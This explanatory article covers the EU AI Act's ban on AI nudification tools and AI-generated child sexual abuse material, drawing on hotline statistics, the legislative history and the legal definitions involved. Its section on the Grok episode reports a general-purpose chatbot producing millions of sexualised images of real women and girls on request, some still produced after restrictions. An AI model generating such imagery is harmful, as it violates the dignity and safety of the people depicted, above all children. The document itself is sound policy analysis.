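# AI-generated child sexual abuse material and the EU AI Act's ban on nudification tools

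## AI-generated abuse material, hotlines and the December 2026 ban

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5(1)(bb) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act has prohibited certain AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Article 5(1)(ba), which began to apply on the same day, concerns non-consensual intimate material, meaning realistic intimate or sexual depictions of an identifiable person made without that person's explicit consent. The tools most closely associated with this material are "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary pictures of someone into realistic nude or sexual images. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, added both points. The rest of the regulation mostly simplifies the AI Act and postpones some of its duties.

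The European Commission and INHOPE both explained the ban on the day it took effect. The Commission's press release, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, concentrates on nudification apps and on the app stores and search engines through which people find them. INHOPE is an international association of hotlines, which take reports of suspected CSAM, assess them and work to have the material removed. Its explainer, *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), covers the child-protection half of the ban.

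### Three kinds of material

CSAM is material that shows the sexual abuse or sexual exploitation of a child. INHOPE's *Did you encounter content online that you suspect to be illegal?*, written for members of the public deciding whether to report something, describes CSAM more simply as images or videos of a child involved in sexual activity, and adds that such files may be evidence of abuse. Directive 2011/93/EU, the EU's main criminal law on the subject, still uses the older term "child pornography", and the new ban uses the directive's definitions.

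AI-generated CSAM is CSAM that someone has made or altered with an AI system, whether or not a real child appears in it. The term covers three kinds of material. Fully synthetic material does not start from an existing photograph or video of a child, and the child it shows may not exist. Manipulated material starts from an existing image or video of a real child, which may already be a record of abuse. The third kind is sexualised images of identifiable children made from ordinary, non-abusive pictures. The last two kinds overlap, because nudifying an ordinary picture is one way of manipulating an image.

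Altered records of abuse, nudified photographs and fully synthetic material are worth distinguishing because the child's situation differs. An altered record of abuse comes from an earlier crime, perhaps against a child whom police have not yet found. A nudified holiday photograph may involve no earlier crime, but the new image harms a particular child. With fully synthetic material, there may be no child to find, though an investigator will not necessarily know that at the outset. INHOPE lists victim identification among the difficulties the technology creates, along with legal definitions, classification and the responsibilities of technology companies.

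The preamble to the amending law describes CSAM, "including wholly or partially synthetic material", as a grave threat to children, partly because it risks normalising sexual violence against them. The ban's wording reflects this view, since point (ba) protects only identifiable people who have not given explicit consent, but point (bb) has neither condition. Point (bb) can therefore cover an image of a fictional child, which (ba) cannot, and a sexualised image of an identifiable child can fall under both.

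### The AI Act and the people it binds

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It is largely a product law, setting common rules for AI systems in the EU's single market to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while supporting innovation. It broadly defines an AI system as, roughly, a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. Image generators easily meet this definition.

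Most of the Act sets conditions on the use of AI. For example, a provider may sell a "high-risk" system if it meets requirements such as those for documentation and data quality. Article 5 instead bans certain AI practices in the EU outright. *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes the list as covering unacceptable risks. Its examples are systems that manipulate or exploit people and systems for social scoring, which rate people by their behaviour. The first of these prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. The European Commission puts the maximum fine for a breach at €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

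Article 5 prohibits practices rather than a technology, and points (ba) and (bb) each name three: placing a system on the market, putting it into service, and using it. *Article 3*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act help desk, defines placing on the market as making a system available in the EU for the first time. Putting into service means supplying it for first use directly to the person who will use it, or for one's own use. Neither point lists developing an AI system's technical ability to generate images, and according to the preamble to the amending law, the ban should not stop providers from doing so.

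Under the AI Act, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark. This includes providers of free apps. The scope clause in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, covers providers who place systems on the EU market, whether they are based in the Union or in a third country.

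Under the AI Act, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal non-professional activity. The amending law prohibits the use of a system only where "the deployer" uses it to generate or manipulate the forbidden material. Read literally, a private individual who does this for no professional reason does not break this part of the Act. Criminal law governs that conduct instead. The ban on use therefore applies mainly to businesses, organisations and people acting professionally.

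The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies and people in every member state from the date it sets, without national parliaments having to pass it. A directive requires member states to achieve a result, and each must write the rules into its own law, a step called transposition, usually within a deadline of a year or more. The ban could therefore start on the same day in all 27 countries, while changes to Directive 2011/93/EU will take longer to apply in court.

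The ban is not completely uniform, however. Point (bb) makes an exception where a "without right" defence applies under national law, meaning that a country's own law treats an otherwise criminal act as lawful, as with some police investigations. Although the prohibition is directly applicable, the scope of this exception could vary between member states because national defences need not match.

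### Hotlines and INHOPE

According to INHOPE's *What is a hotline?* (2022), anyone can anonymously report suspected child sexual abuse material, normally by submitting its web address to the hotline in their country. Hotline analysts, who are not police officers but are trained by INHOPE and INTERPOL, the international police organisation, examine each report. If the material is illegal, the hotline passes the report to the national police and notifies the internet company so that it can remove the material. This spares police from sorting through every public report, many of which turn out not to involve illegal material.

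A hotline's first aim is to get the material removed. INHOPE's *The Role of Our Hotlines* pairs removal with a report to law enforcement for victim identification. Synthetic material most obviously complicates the second step, because someone must work out whether there is a victim to identify. Some hotlines also handle other content, such as grooming, racism or terrorist material, depending on their national mandate.

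INHOPE began in 1999 with nine European hotlines. By the end of 2025 it had 57 in 52 countries, and by December 2026 it had 58, across the Americas, Africa, Europe, Asia and Oceania. The European Commission, the internet industry and the member hotlines fund its work. INHOPE's *Join the network* reports 221 analysts for 57 hotlines, an average of about four each. To join, an organisation needs legal authority to operate, working relationships with police and internet companies, and the capacity to analyse reports safely.

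The network's central tool is ICCAM, a platform that hotlines use to exchange reports and coordinate removals across borders. INTERPOL hosts it, according to a March policy statement (INHOPE, 2026). Hotlines exchange reports because people often report material stored on a server in another country, where only the local hotline has the contacts to get it removed quickly.

According to INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025*, hotlines entered 4,781,125 suspected records into ICCAM in 2025, up from 1,055,210 in 2024. Each record is the web address of a single image or video. Analysts confirmed 3,235,179 of the 2025 records as illegal. INHOPE says suspected records increased by more than 450%, but the 2025 total is about 4.5 times the 2024 total, an increase of roughly 350%.

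Even the corrected figure does not measure how much more CSAM exists. Bulgaria alone accounted for 72% of the suspected records that hotlines processed, and the data include material that organisations searched for as well as material that the public reported. A few hotlines searching harder could produce much of such a rise. The totals also cover suspected CSAM of every kind, not just AI-generated material, although INHOPE does list AI-generated content among the things that increased in 2025.

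### INHOPE's account of the ban

INHOPE had joined other organisations in calling for a global ban on nudifying apps, according to Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM*. INHOPE's explainer of 2 December is nonetheless restrained, and gives nearly as much attention to the limits of the new rules as to the rules themselves.

INHOPE describes two situations for providers. In the first, the provider specifically intends the system to generate or manipulate CSAM. In the second, the system was built for something else, but CSAM is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, a user can obtain it without significant technical modification, and adequate safeguards are missing. The second situation applies to much more of the ordinary AI industry, because a provider can be in it through neglect alone.

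The rules prohibit users from deliberately using an AI system to generate or manipulate CSAM. The preamble to the amending law confirms that accidental generation does not count. INHOPE's explainer does not mention the exception for personal non-professional activity, so someone who reads only the explainer could think the ban on use is wider than it is.

INHOPE stresses that the ban does not cover all generative AI or all image generators. A general-purpose image tool with adequate safeguards remains lawful. Using a poorly protected tool for innocent purposes is also lawful, though its provider may be in breach. INHOPE also points to the "without right" defence, which can cover certain criminal investigations and authorised testing of AI systems. Providers need to test whether their safeguards work, and without some legal protection, the testers could themselves be committing an offence.

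The explainer distinguishes the EU's 27 member states from the rest of Europe. The AI Act does not apply to a non-EU country merely because it is in Europe, but it does apply to a company on another continent that places its system on the EU market. In INHOPE's view, the main change is that the ban extends responsibility to providers who make certain systems available. Earlier law dealt chiefly with the people who create or distribute the material.

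Several other laws surround it:

- Directive 2011/93/EU requires every member state to treat the production, distribution and possession of CSAM as crimes, subject to certain exceptions.
- The recast directive, a revision on which the European Parliament and the Council of member states' governments reached provisional agreement in June 2026, addresses AI-generated CSAM and the systems designed or adapted to produce it, but still needs formal adoption and then transposition.
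- Directive (EU) 2024/1385, on violence against women, requires member states to criminalise the non-consensual sharing of certain intimate images, including manipulated ones.
- The interim regulation, an exception to EU privacy rules that lets message services search voluntarily for CSAM, lapsed between 3 April and 31 July 2026, as the British hotline the Internet Watch Foundation records, and now runs until 3 April 2028.
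- The proposed Regulation to Prevent and Combat Child Sexual Abuse, still under negotiation, would set lasting duties for online services to assess risks and to detect, report and remove CSAM.
- The Digital Services Act governs online platforms, and under it the Commission has asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do about nudification apps.

Online services rely on hashes for much of their searching for abuse material. A hash is a short code computed from a file or image that lets software recognise known material without anyone viewing it again.

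INHOPE closes with four tasks that the legislation leaves open. Providers must put safeguards in place, and national authorities must check that they have. Those authorities must also cooperate so that enforcement is consistent across countries. Hotlines, companies and police must keep cooperating across borders, and reporting, assessment and removal must continue. Safeguards and enforcement are about getting providers to obey the ban. Cross-border cooperation, reporting, assessment and removal would still be needed even if every provider obeyed it, because the ban does not remove material already online.

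Much of that remaining work falls to the EU. In INHOPE's figures for 2025, five member states (the Netherlands, Romania, Luxembourg, Bulgaria and France) together hosted 64% of confirmed CSAM. INHOPE also reports that a local hotline can cut the time to removal from as much as 41 days to as little as 1.4 days.

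## Why the EU added the ban

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, found a record amount of AI-generated CSAM in 2025. In the first half of 2026, while EU lawmakers were negotiating the ban, it found more AI-generated still images than in all of 2025. But AI-generated files were a small share of the CSAM its analysts handled.

### What the hotlines have counted

The figures below come from IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, which covers still images, and its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. IWF's analysts grade illegal material in three categories, from A (most severe) to C (least severe).

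| IWF's finds in 2025 | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| All CSAM | 449,298 | 63,682 |
| AI-generated CSAM | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| AI-generated share | 1% | 5% |
| Category A, among AI-generated files | 23% | 65% |
| Category A, among other files | 15% | 43% |

AI-generated files were more likely than others to be in Category A, and the gap was much wider for videos than for still images. AI-generated still images were also more likely to be in Category C, at the other end of the scale (64%, compared with 50% of other images).

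Of the AI-generated images, 97% showed girls and 44% showed children who appeared to be seven to ten years old. In other imagery, the largest age group was 11 to 13. Finds of imagery showing children aged three to six rose by 31% in a year, the fastest growth of any age group. These figures do not measure the number of children depicted, because the same child can appear many times and some creators produce large sets of images of one child. The IWF's analysts often see new imagery of real children whom they recognise from records of earlier abuse.

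The growth rate depends heavily on whether images and videos are counted together. IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026), a press release of 24 March, combines them and reports a total of 8,029 for 2025, a rise of 14%. IWF had found only 13 AI-generated videos in 2024, so a 14% rise implies that it found about 7,000 still images that year. The number of images it found therefore fell by roughly a third in 2025, while the number of videos grew more than 260-fold.

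Press reports sometimes omit this distinction. *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’*, a Euronews article by Heinz and Batista Cabanas, reported a 26,385% increase in AI-generated CSAM since 2024. That figure counts only videos, which rose from 13 to 3,443.

Other growth rates are based on reports or web pages instead of files. One report to IWF can contain several web addresses, images or videos. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* refers to reports to IWF containing realistic AI-generated CSAM, which rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025. The Japan Times reported a 400% rise in web pages, from 42 in the first half of 2024 to 210 in the first half of 2025.

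*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The increase is 38% if the 2025 total is taken from IWF's annual data, which gives 4,586. The 2026 figure covers only still images and is already close to the roughly 7,000 implied for all of 2024. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex. According to IWF, some of the images showed children under two.

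All these counts use a UK legal test. IWF treats an AI-generated image as equivalent to a photograph if nobody could tell it apart from one. Cartoon-style and other non-photographic images are also illegal in the UK, but IWF records them separately, and only 81 of those it recorded in 2025 were AI-generated.

Like INHOPE's totals, the counts depend on where analysts look. Desmarais (2026), writing for Euronews, attributed the 2025 total to user reports, but IWF (2026) combines reports from the public, companies and police with the results of its own searches. One website with a large collection can raise a year's total, and the total leaves out material that people make but never share.

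The count of AI-generated images may be too low because the images have become more realistic. IWF's analysts used to recognise many of them by their polished look, but found in 2025 that this no longer worked because many now resemble ordinary, imperfect photographs. Some may therefore have been counted among the far more numerous photographs, which could explain part of the apparent fall that year. For these reasons, a change in the number of AI-generated images found is weak evidence of how much people are producing.

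INHOPE's data are broader, but the network's annual report for 2025 has no separate figure for AI-generated material. INHOPE's *Webinar Recap* (2026), an account of the report's launch, says only that volumes of such imagery have grown "from the hundreds to the thousands". If that refers to records, even 9,999 of them would be about 0.3% of the 3.2 million that analysts confirmed as illegal.

Better Internet for Kids, an EU online-safety platform, says 28 hotlines in 26 countries received 8,077 reports of computer-generated CSAM in the first quarter of 2026, 151% more than in the previous quarter. These were about 2% of the 345,812 reports the hotlines received in total. "Computer-generated" is a broader term than "AI-generated", and two quarters are too few to establish a trend.

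Combining hotline figures from different countries also mixes legal standards. INHOPE notes that national laws differ on who is a child and what qualifies as CSAM. According to IWF, not every EU member state outlaws AI-generated CSAM. Two hotlines could therefore classify the same image differently.

### What children report

Children's own reports do not depend on how hard analysts search. Under-18s in the UK can report nude or sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, a confidential service that IWF runs with the counselling service Childline. Since 2025 they have been able to say whether they think an image is fake.

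IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives the results:

| Reports involving suspected fakes | All of 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 397 | 420 |
| Reports with imagery that met the legal threshold for CSAM | 221 | 268 |

IWF's analysts decided whether the imagery was illegal, but relied on the child's belief about whether it was fake. The category also includes images edited without AI, and part of the rise could come from more young people knowing about the service. Even so, in each case a real child found, or feared, that a sexual image of them was circulating, and the half-year total is higher than the previous full year's on both measures.

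Surveys can reach children who never contact a hotline. Heinz and Batista Cabanas cite a 2026 study of 11 countries by UNICEF, the UN children's agency. It found that at least 1.2 million children had their images manipulated into sexual deepfakes in 2025. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording generated or altered with AI. The UNICEF figure is an estimate of children affected, so it cannot be compared directly with counts of files.

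### The Grok episode

In late December 2025, the AI company xAI gave its chatbot Grok an image-editing feature on the social network X. Users had it make sexualised versions of photographs of women and girls, which appeared publicly on X. The New York Times (2026) analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January, using one AI model to find images of women and another to classify them as sexual or not. Journalists then checked a selection by hand. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

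The widely repeated figure of 23,000 images of children in 11 days comes from a different study, published on 22 January 2026 by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit campaign group. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images that Grok had publicly posted on X, and classified the sample with the help of AI. The sample covered 29 December to 8 January.

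CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. It identified 101 sexualised images of children, about one in 200 of the sample. Applying the same proportions to all 4.6 million images gives roughly 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children.

The second estimate rests on only 101 images, so a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors would add to this uncertainty, although a CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner, for its article *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, that people had reviewed the sample manually. The spokesperson described the 23,000 as images that "appear to depict children".

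The figure is an estimate of sexualised images, not of CSAM as the law defines it. EU law broadly requires sexually explicit conduct, or a depiction of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes, and an image can be sexualised without meeting that test. Some of the 101 images may well have met it, but the published totals do not count those separately. Child Helpline International, an association of helplines that campaigned for the ban, wrote that Grok had generated "around 23,000 CSAM images", but CCDH's figures do not support that claim.

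In *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, Seck and Maier (2026) of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights organisation, make a similar point about adults. They note that many of Grok's images, such as those of women in bikinis, would not necessarily fall under the ban lawmakers were then discussing.

X restricted the feature on 14 January. The next day, 29% of the sexualised images of children that CCDH identified in its sample were still on the platform, according to South West Londoner. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app was still producing sexualised images of real people after the restriction. The European Commission opened an investigation into X in January under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

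The Grok episode mattered for the design of the ban because Grok is a general-purpose chatbot, and a law against only purpose-built nudification apps would not have covered it.

### How the ban entered the AI Act

Lawmakers were already working on the bill that became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The bill gave campaigners a chance to expand the AI Act's list of prohibited practices.

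Seven organisations, including INHOPE, the IWF and the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, called for a global ban on nudifying apps. They also wanted AI companies to build in protections from the start. Policy staff at Child Helpline International, another of the seven, took the campaign to EU decision-makers and asked for a legal ban.

By mid-February 2026, EU governments were preparing to discuss bans on sexual deepfakes and AI-generated CSAM. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries to discuss banning sexual deepfakes, AI-generated CSAM*, reported growing political support for the bans, but also legal and procedural concerns about their scope and timing.

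Parliament and the Council each proposed amendments, and they agreed on the central point. According to Seck and Maier, both versions prohibited a system only if its provider had not put in place effective safeguards against the forbidden images. Both also said little about which safeguards would be enough.

Negotiators for the two institutions reached a deal on 7 May that covered both purpose-built systems and poorly protected general-purpose ones. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament (MEP), was one of the rapporteurs, the members who steer a bill through Parliament. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits him with leading the push for the measure.

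Parliament gave its final approval in June, with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). MEPs voted on the whole package, which also postponed other AI Act duties and changed rules on machinery, so the result does not measure support for the ban alone. The law followed on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. The prohibitions started to apply on 2 December, a little over eleven months after Grok's new feature appeared.

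### Whether existing law was enough

Much of what happened on X was arguably unlawful already. Seck and Maier make this argument most fully, although they support the ban as an important step. Under the DSA, every online platform must remove illegal content, including CSAM, once it becomes aware of it. Very large platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, every year and before they introduce important new features. Seck and Maier think X very probably did not make a good-faith assessment before it released the picture-editing feature, which would be a clear breach.

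Other laws reached parts of the problem:

- The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, restricts the use of people's personal data, which can include their photographs. Investigators opened cases against X under this law too.
- The directive on violence against women, which covers manipulated intimate images, will take effect across the member states in 2027.
- The AI Act already required labels on deepfakes.
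- A code of practice under the AI Act lists non-consensual intimate imagery and CSAM among the risks that providers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models should consider.

Supporters of the ban replied that these rules mostly applied only after the harm was done. McNamara told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that people perceived a "lacuna", or gap, in the law. The two journalists describe the DSA as reactive because platforms remove deepfakes only after learning about them. A label does not prevent anyone from making an image, and by the time a platform deletes one, other people may have copied it.

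This description of the DSA goes too far. The DSA's duty to assess a new feature before launch is preventive, and much of the Grok episode might not have happened if X had complied with it. In the Grok case, stricter enforcement of existing law could have achieved much of what the ban is meant to do.

The reply is much stronger for tools that are not part of a large platform. Seck and Maier accept that the DSA applies only to online platforms and search engines, so a standalone nudification app may fall outside it. The AI Act's code of practice does not solve this problem, because it covers only the most powerful models and lets their providers decide whether to assess and mitigate these risks. Before the ban, a small company could offer an image generator that had no safeguards against producing CSAM, and this would not breach either set of rules.

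Criminal law mainly targets individuals, one case at a time. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky defended the ban for this reason, telling Heinz and Batista Cabanas that "we cannot enforce human behaviour here" and that lawmakers were therefore going after the technology. The UK has also targeted the technology, but through criminal law. According to Pandey, it is now an offence there to adapt an AI model to create CSAM or to distribute such a model. However, IWF points out that UK law does not require companies to test their AI systems for this risk before release. The EU ban comes closer to such a requirement because it also covers neglect.

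Seck and Maier's main doubts were about how the ban would work. No safeguard can prevent every forbidden image, so providers and authorities need to know how much protection is enough. Strict filters may also block lawful pictures. A ban on non-consensual images also requires a way to check consent, which could mean identity checks that threaten people's privacy, especially that of sex workers. CSAM does not raise the consent problem, because it is banned regardless of consent.

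## Which material the ban covers

Article 5(1)(bb), added by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), relies on Directive 2011/93/EU to define CSAM. It uses the directive's definitions of abuse material, in Article 2(c), and of live performances, in Article 2(e). Whether an image generator's output falls under the ban therefore depends on a criminal-law directive from December 2011, about a decade before today's image generators appeared.

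Borrowing the definition is useful in practice because police, courts and AI regulators all start from the same one. But lawmakers wrote it to judge what a person did with a particular file, and the AI Act applies it to systems that can produce any number of files.

Because the AI Act borrows the directive's definition, the ban's scope is also set at EU level. The directive sets minimum rules, so a member state can criminalise more than it requires, but a broader national definition does not widen the AI Act's ban. Denmark did not take part in the directive and is not bound by it. But the AI Act applies in all 27 member states, so AI companies in Denmark now have to work with the directive's definition.

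### The definition in the 2011 directive

The EU's *Directive 2011/93/EU* (originally misprinted as 2011/92/EU) defines a child as any person under 18, regardless of the age of sexual consent. That age is generally between 14 and 16 in Europe, according to *Overlapping offences, divergent logics* (Rigotti, Pasvanti Gkioka and colleagues, 2025), a law-journal article on how EU law treats sexual imagery of minors.

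Article 2(c) defines what the directive calls "child pornography". It has four alternatives, which lawyers call limbs, and material needs to meet only one of them:

- **(i) Real children, conduct:** material that visually depicts a child engaged in sexually explicit conduct, whether real or simulated.
- **(ii) Real children, nudity:** any depiction of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes.
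- **(iii) Apparent children:** the same two kinds of content, but showing a person who appears to be a child, for primarily sexual purposes.
- **(iv) Realistic images:** realistic images of a child engaged in sexually explicit conduct, or of a child's sexual organs, for primarily sexual purposes.

The short labels are not in the directive, and "real" in the first two is an interpretation. Those two limbs refer only to "a child", but if they already covered invented children, the limb on realistic images would add very little.

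Article 2(e) defines a "pornographic performance" as a live exhibition of a child, in person or online, that is aimed at an audience and has the same two kinds of content. According to the directive's preamble, the exhibition must be organised, and personal face-to-face communication between consenting peers does not count. Including performances in the AI ban matters because software can alter a live video stream without anyone saving a file.

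Unlike Article 2(c), the definition of a performance does not separately cover people who appear to be children or realistic images of children, so a live stream of a wholly synthetic child does not fit that definition well. The stream probably still falls under the ban, because it consists of realistic images and Article 2(c) does not require them to be recorded.

### Synthetic, altered and apparent children

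A fully synthetic picture that looks like a photograph falls under the part of the definition that covers realistic images. This could be disputed, because the directive defines a child as a "person" and a fictional child is not one. Rigotti and colleagues report a continuing debate about how far the definition should extend to purely virtual children, with doubts about the legal basis for criminalising such images and about how much they harm actual children.

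For the AI Act, the broader reading is much more likely to prevail, because the preamble to the amending law counts synthetic material as CSAM. Recitals, the numbered paragraphs of a preamble, are not binding on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret a law's articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent website's copy of the preamble, points out. The directive also gives the broader reading some support, because it lets member states exempt certain privately made realistic images if their maker used no material from the other three parts of the definition. Lawmakers evidently expected that such images could be made without a recording of abuse.

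An altered photograph of a real child usually also falls under the limb on realistic images. Rigotti and colleagues read "realistic images" as covering digitally created or altered pictures, including deepfakes. If the original recorded abuse, the altered version will often meet the first limb as well, because it still depicts a real child in sexually explicit conduct. If the original was an ordinary photograph, the child took part in nothing sexual. A lawyer could argue that the altered version still meets the first limb because it shows "simulated" conduct, but the argument is unnecessary if the result is realistic.

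Someone who only appears to be a child comes under the third limb. The directive's wording suggests that lawmakers had real people in mind, since one of its national options deals with a person who was in fact 18 or older "at the time of depiction". A synthetic figure has no date of birth, so an assessor can only judge how old it looks, and two careful people may disagree about a figure who could be 17 or 20. Rigotti and colleagues mention that identifying a depiction of a child is difficult, which they treat as a wider problem with the definition.

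### "Realistic" and "for primarily sexual purposes"

The directive defines neither expression in its list of definitions. Recital 12 of the amending law explains realism, but only for the ban on non-consensual intimate material. Under that recital, material is realistic if the person's face, voice or body appears in a credible, lifelike way, even if the setting is fantastical or the body doesn't match the person's actual body. Cartoonish and physically impossible bodies do not count as realistic.

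An authority could sensibly use the same test for CSAM, since the two bans are adjacent and both use the word "realistic". It is not obliged to, because the word in point (bb) comes from the directive. The choice could matter for images with visible flaws. A picture with a lifelike body but an obvious error in the background would pass the recital's test, but it might fail a test based on whether anyone could mistake it for a photograph.

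The words "for primarily sexual purposes" exclude some depictions of naked children from the definition, such as a family's bath-time photograph or an illustration in a paediatrics textbook. The directive's preamble refers to images "produced or used" for such purposes, so a later user's purpose can matter as well as the maker's.

The phrase does not appear in the first limb. Material that shows a real child in sexually explicit conduct therefore meets the definition whatever its purpose, although a "without right" defence may protect someone who handles it for a legitimate reason. In the last two limbs the phrase comes at the end, after a comma, and it is unclear whether it qualifies only the nudity or also the sexual conduct. For realistic images, the preamble links it to the conduct too. The ambiguity will rarely decide a case, because images of that kind seldom have another main purpose.

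A purpose test is harder to apply to software than to a file. A textbook publisher and an offender might use the same medical-illustration tool, and its provider sees only what each of them types and uploads. The AI Act addresses this with separate conditions on what providers intend and what they can reasonably foresee.

### How the two bans differ

Points (ba) and (bb) have the same structure, but their definitions differ in almost every respect.

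| | Point (ba): non-consensual intimate material | Point (bb): CSAM |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable person | Required, at any age | Not required |
| Content | Intimate parts or sexually explicit activities | Sexually explicit conduct, or sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes |
| Realism | Always required | Required only under the limb on realistic images |
| Consent | Valid explicit consent lifts the ban | Irrelevant |
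| Media | Images, videos, audio and similar material | Visual material and live performances |
| Exceptions | Edits that neither increase exposure nor change the nature of the sexual activity | Cases where a "without right" defence applies under national law |

Point (ba) is broader than point (bb) in at least one respect. The "intimate parts" in point (ba) include the buttocks and female breasts, according to recital 12, while the directive refers only to "sexual organs", which it does not define. In some cases involving nudified pictures of girls, point (ba) may therefore be the safer legal basis.

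The exception for minor edits, in paragraph 1b of Article 5, applies when an AI system changes existing intimate material without increasing the exposure of intimate parts or altering the nature of the sexual activity. The recital's examples are changing the background, adding a text heading and improving the contrast or brightness. None of these counts as manipulation under point (ba).

Paragraph 1b mentions only point (ba). On a literal reading, then, using AI to brighten an existing abuse image is "manipulating" CSAM, even though the picture shows nothing new. There is good reason to treat the two differently, because a person may have agreed to the original intimate picture, in which case adjusting its colours does no further harm, whereas no original CSAM is acceptable.

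Read literally, the ban also covers useful work. Investigators may sharpen an image to find clues about where a child is, and a hotline may use software that blurs images to protect its analysts. Both have to rely on the "without right" defence, which the directive's preamble connects with criminal investigations and with hotlines that report CSAM. Ordinary photo editors can also brighten any picture a user uploads. Whether their providers breach the ban depends on the conditions for providers, including whether they have adequate safeguards.

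### Why a child's consent does not count

The two bans have different purposes. Rigotti and colleagues explain that the law on non-consensual intimate material protects people's sexual autonomy, so the wrong is the lack of consent. The law on CSAM protects children's development from abuse and exploitation. It generally treats children as too immature to agree to such material being produced or circulated, so their apparent agreement is irrelevant. A consent test would also make no sense for a fictional child, who can neither give nor refuse consent.

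The hardest cases involve teenagers who are old enough to consent to sex but are still under 18. Rigotti and colleagues argue that the law should respect these teenagers' growing autonomy, for example when two of them willingly exchange pictures. The directive allows member states not to punish the making or possession of material involving such teenagers if they consented, the material is only for the private use of those involved and there was no abuse.

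That option limits criminal liability but does not change the definition that the AI Act borrows. If a 17-year-old agrees to let someone make a sexual image of them with AI, the image can still be CSAM under point (bb). Even if the teenager's agreement met every condition for consent in point (ba), it would lift only the ban in that point.

The argument about autonomy is much weaker against the AI Act than against criminal law. The Act's ban applies to the company that supplies the tool, and a company cannot claim a teenager's right to explore their own sexuality. The ban on use does not apply to a teenager acting privately.

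### Hard cases

The ban is only days old, so no court has ruled on the doubtful cases. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on both prohibitions and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Such guidelines can guide authorities, but the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the law means.

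A cartoon of a fictional child most likely falls outside point (bb) because the image is not realistic. The first limb covers "any material" that visually depicts a child and does not mention realism, but if it included drawings of invented children, lawmakers would hardly have needed a separate limb for realistic images. The position is less clear for a cartoon of a real, identifiable child, since it depicts an actual child and the first limb covers simulated conduct. For lifelike computer-generated characters, the answer depends on how realistic they look. National criminal law may prohibit drawings that the AI Act does not cover.

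**Text.** The definition does not cover written stories or chatbot conversations. Two parts of it require material that "visually depicts" someone, and another requires images. The part on nudity covers "any depiction", which could in theory include a description in words, but the directive's preamble describes this whole class of material as images. Point (bb) therefore does not cover an AI system that produces only text.

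**Audio.** A sound recording without images also appears to fall outside point (bb). Point (ba) explicitly includes audio, so that ban can cover a realistic fake recording of an identifiable child in sexually explicit activity. If the voice belongs to no identifiable person, neither ban clearly applies. Hotline counts may be a poor measure of how common audio-only material is, since IWF typically does not assess audio-only reports. A video with sound can still meet the definition through its images alone.

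**Revealing clothing.** A picture of a minor in swimwear or underwear, with no nudity and no sexual conduct, is normally outside both bans. Recital 12 excludes partially nude depictions from point (ba) if they reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. The directive does not cover images that are merely sexualised. Suggestive poses are the uncertain cases, because the directive does not define "sexually explicit conduct" and national courts may interpret the term differently.

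**An adult who looks younger.** If an AI system alters sexual material of an adult so that the person appears to be a child, the result falls under the part of the ban that covers apparent children. The adult's consent makes no difference under point (bb). Member states may choose not to punish such material under criminal law if the person was at least 18 at the time. Rigotti and colleagues give the example of adult performers whom producers made look younger.

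A provider probably could not invoke a national exemption of this kind as a "without right" defence, though this is less certain. The directive lists the exemption separately from the words "without right", and recital 13 of the amending law links the AI Act's exception to those words alone. But a country may have written its exemption as a defence, in which case its courts would have to decide.

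### When the recast directive replaces the old one

The definition is about to change. Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on a recast directive in June 2026, but it still needs formal adoption. The definition in the 2011 directive applies until the recast replaces it.

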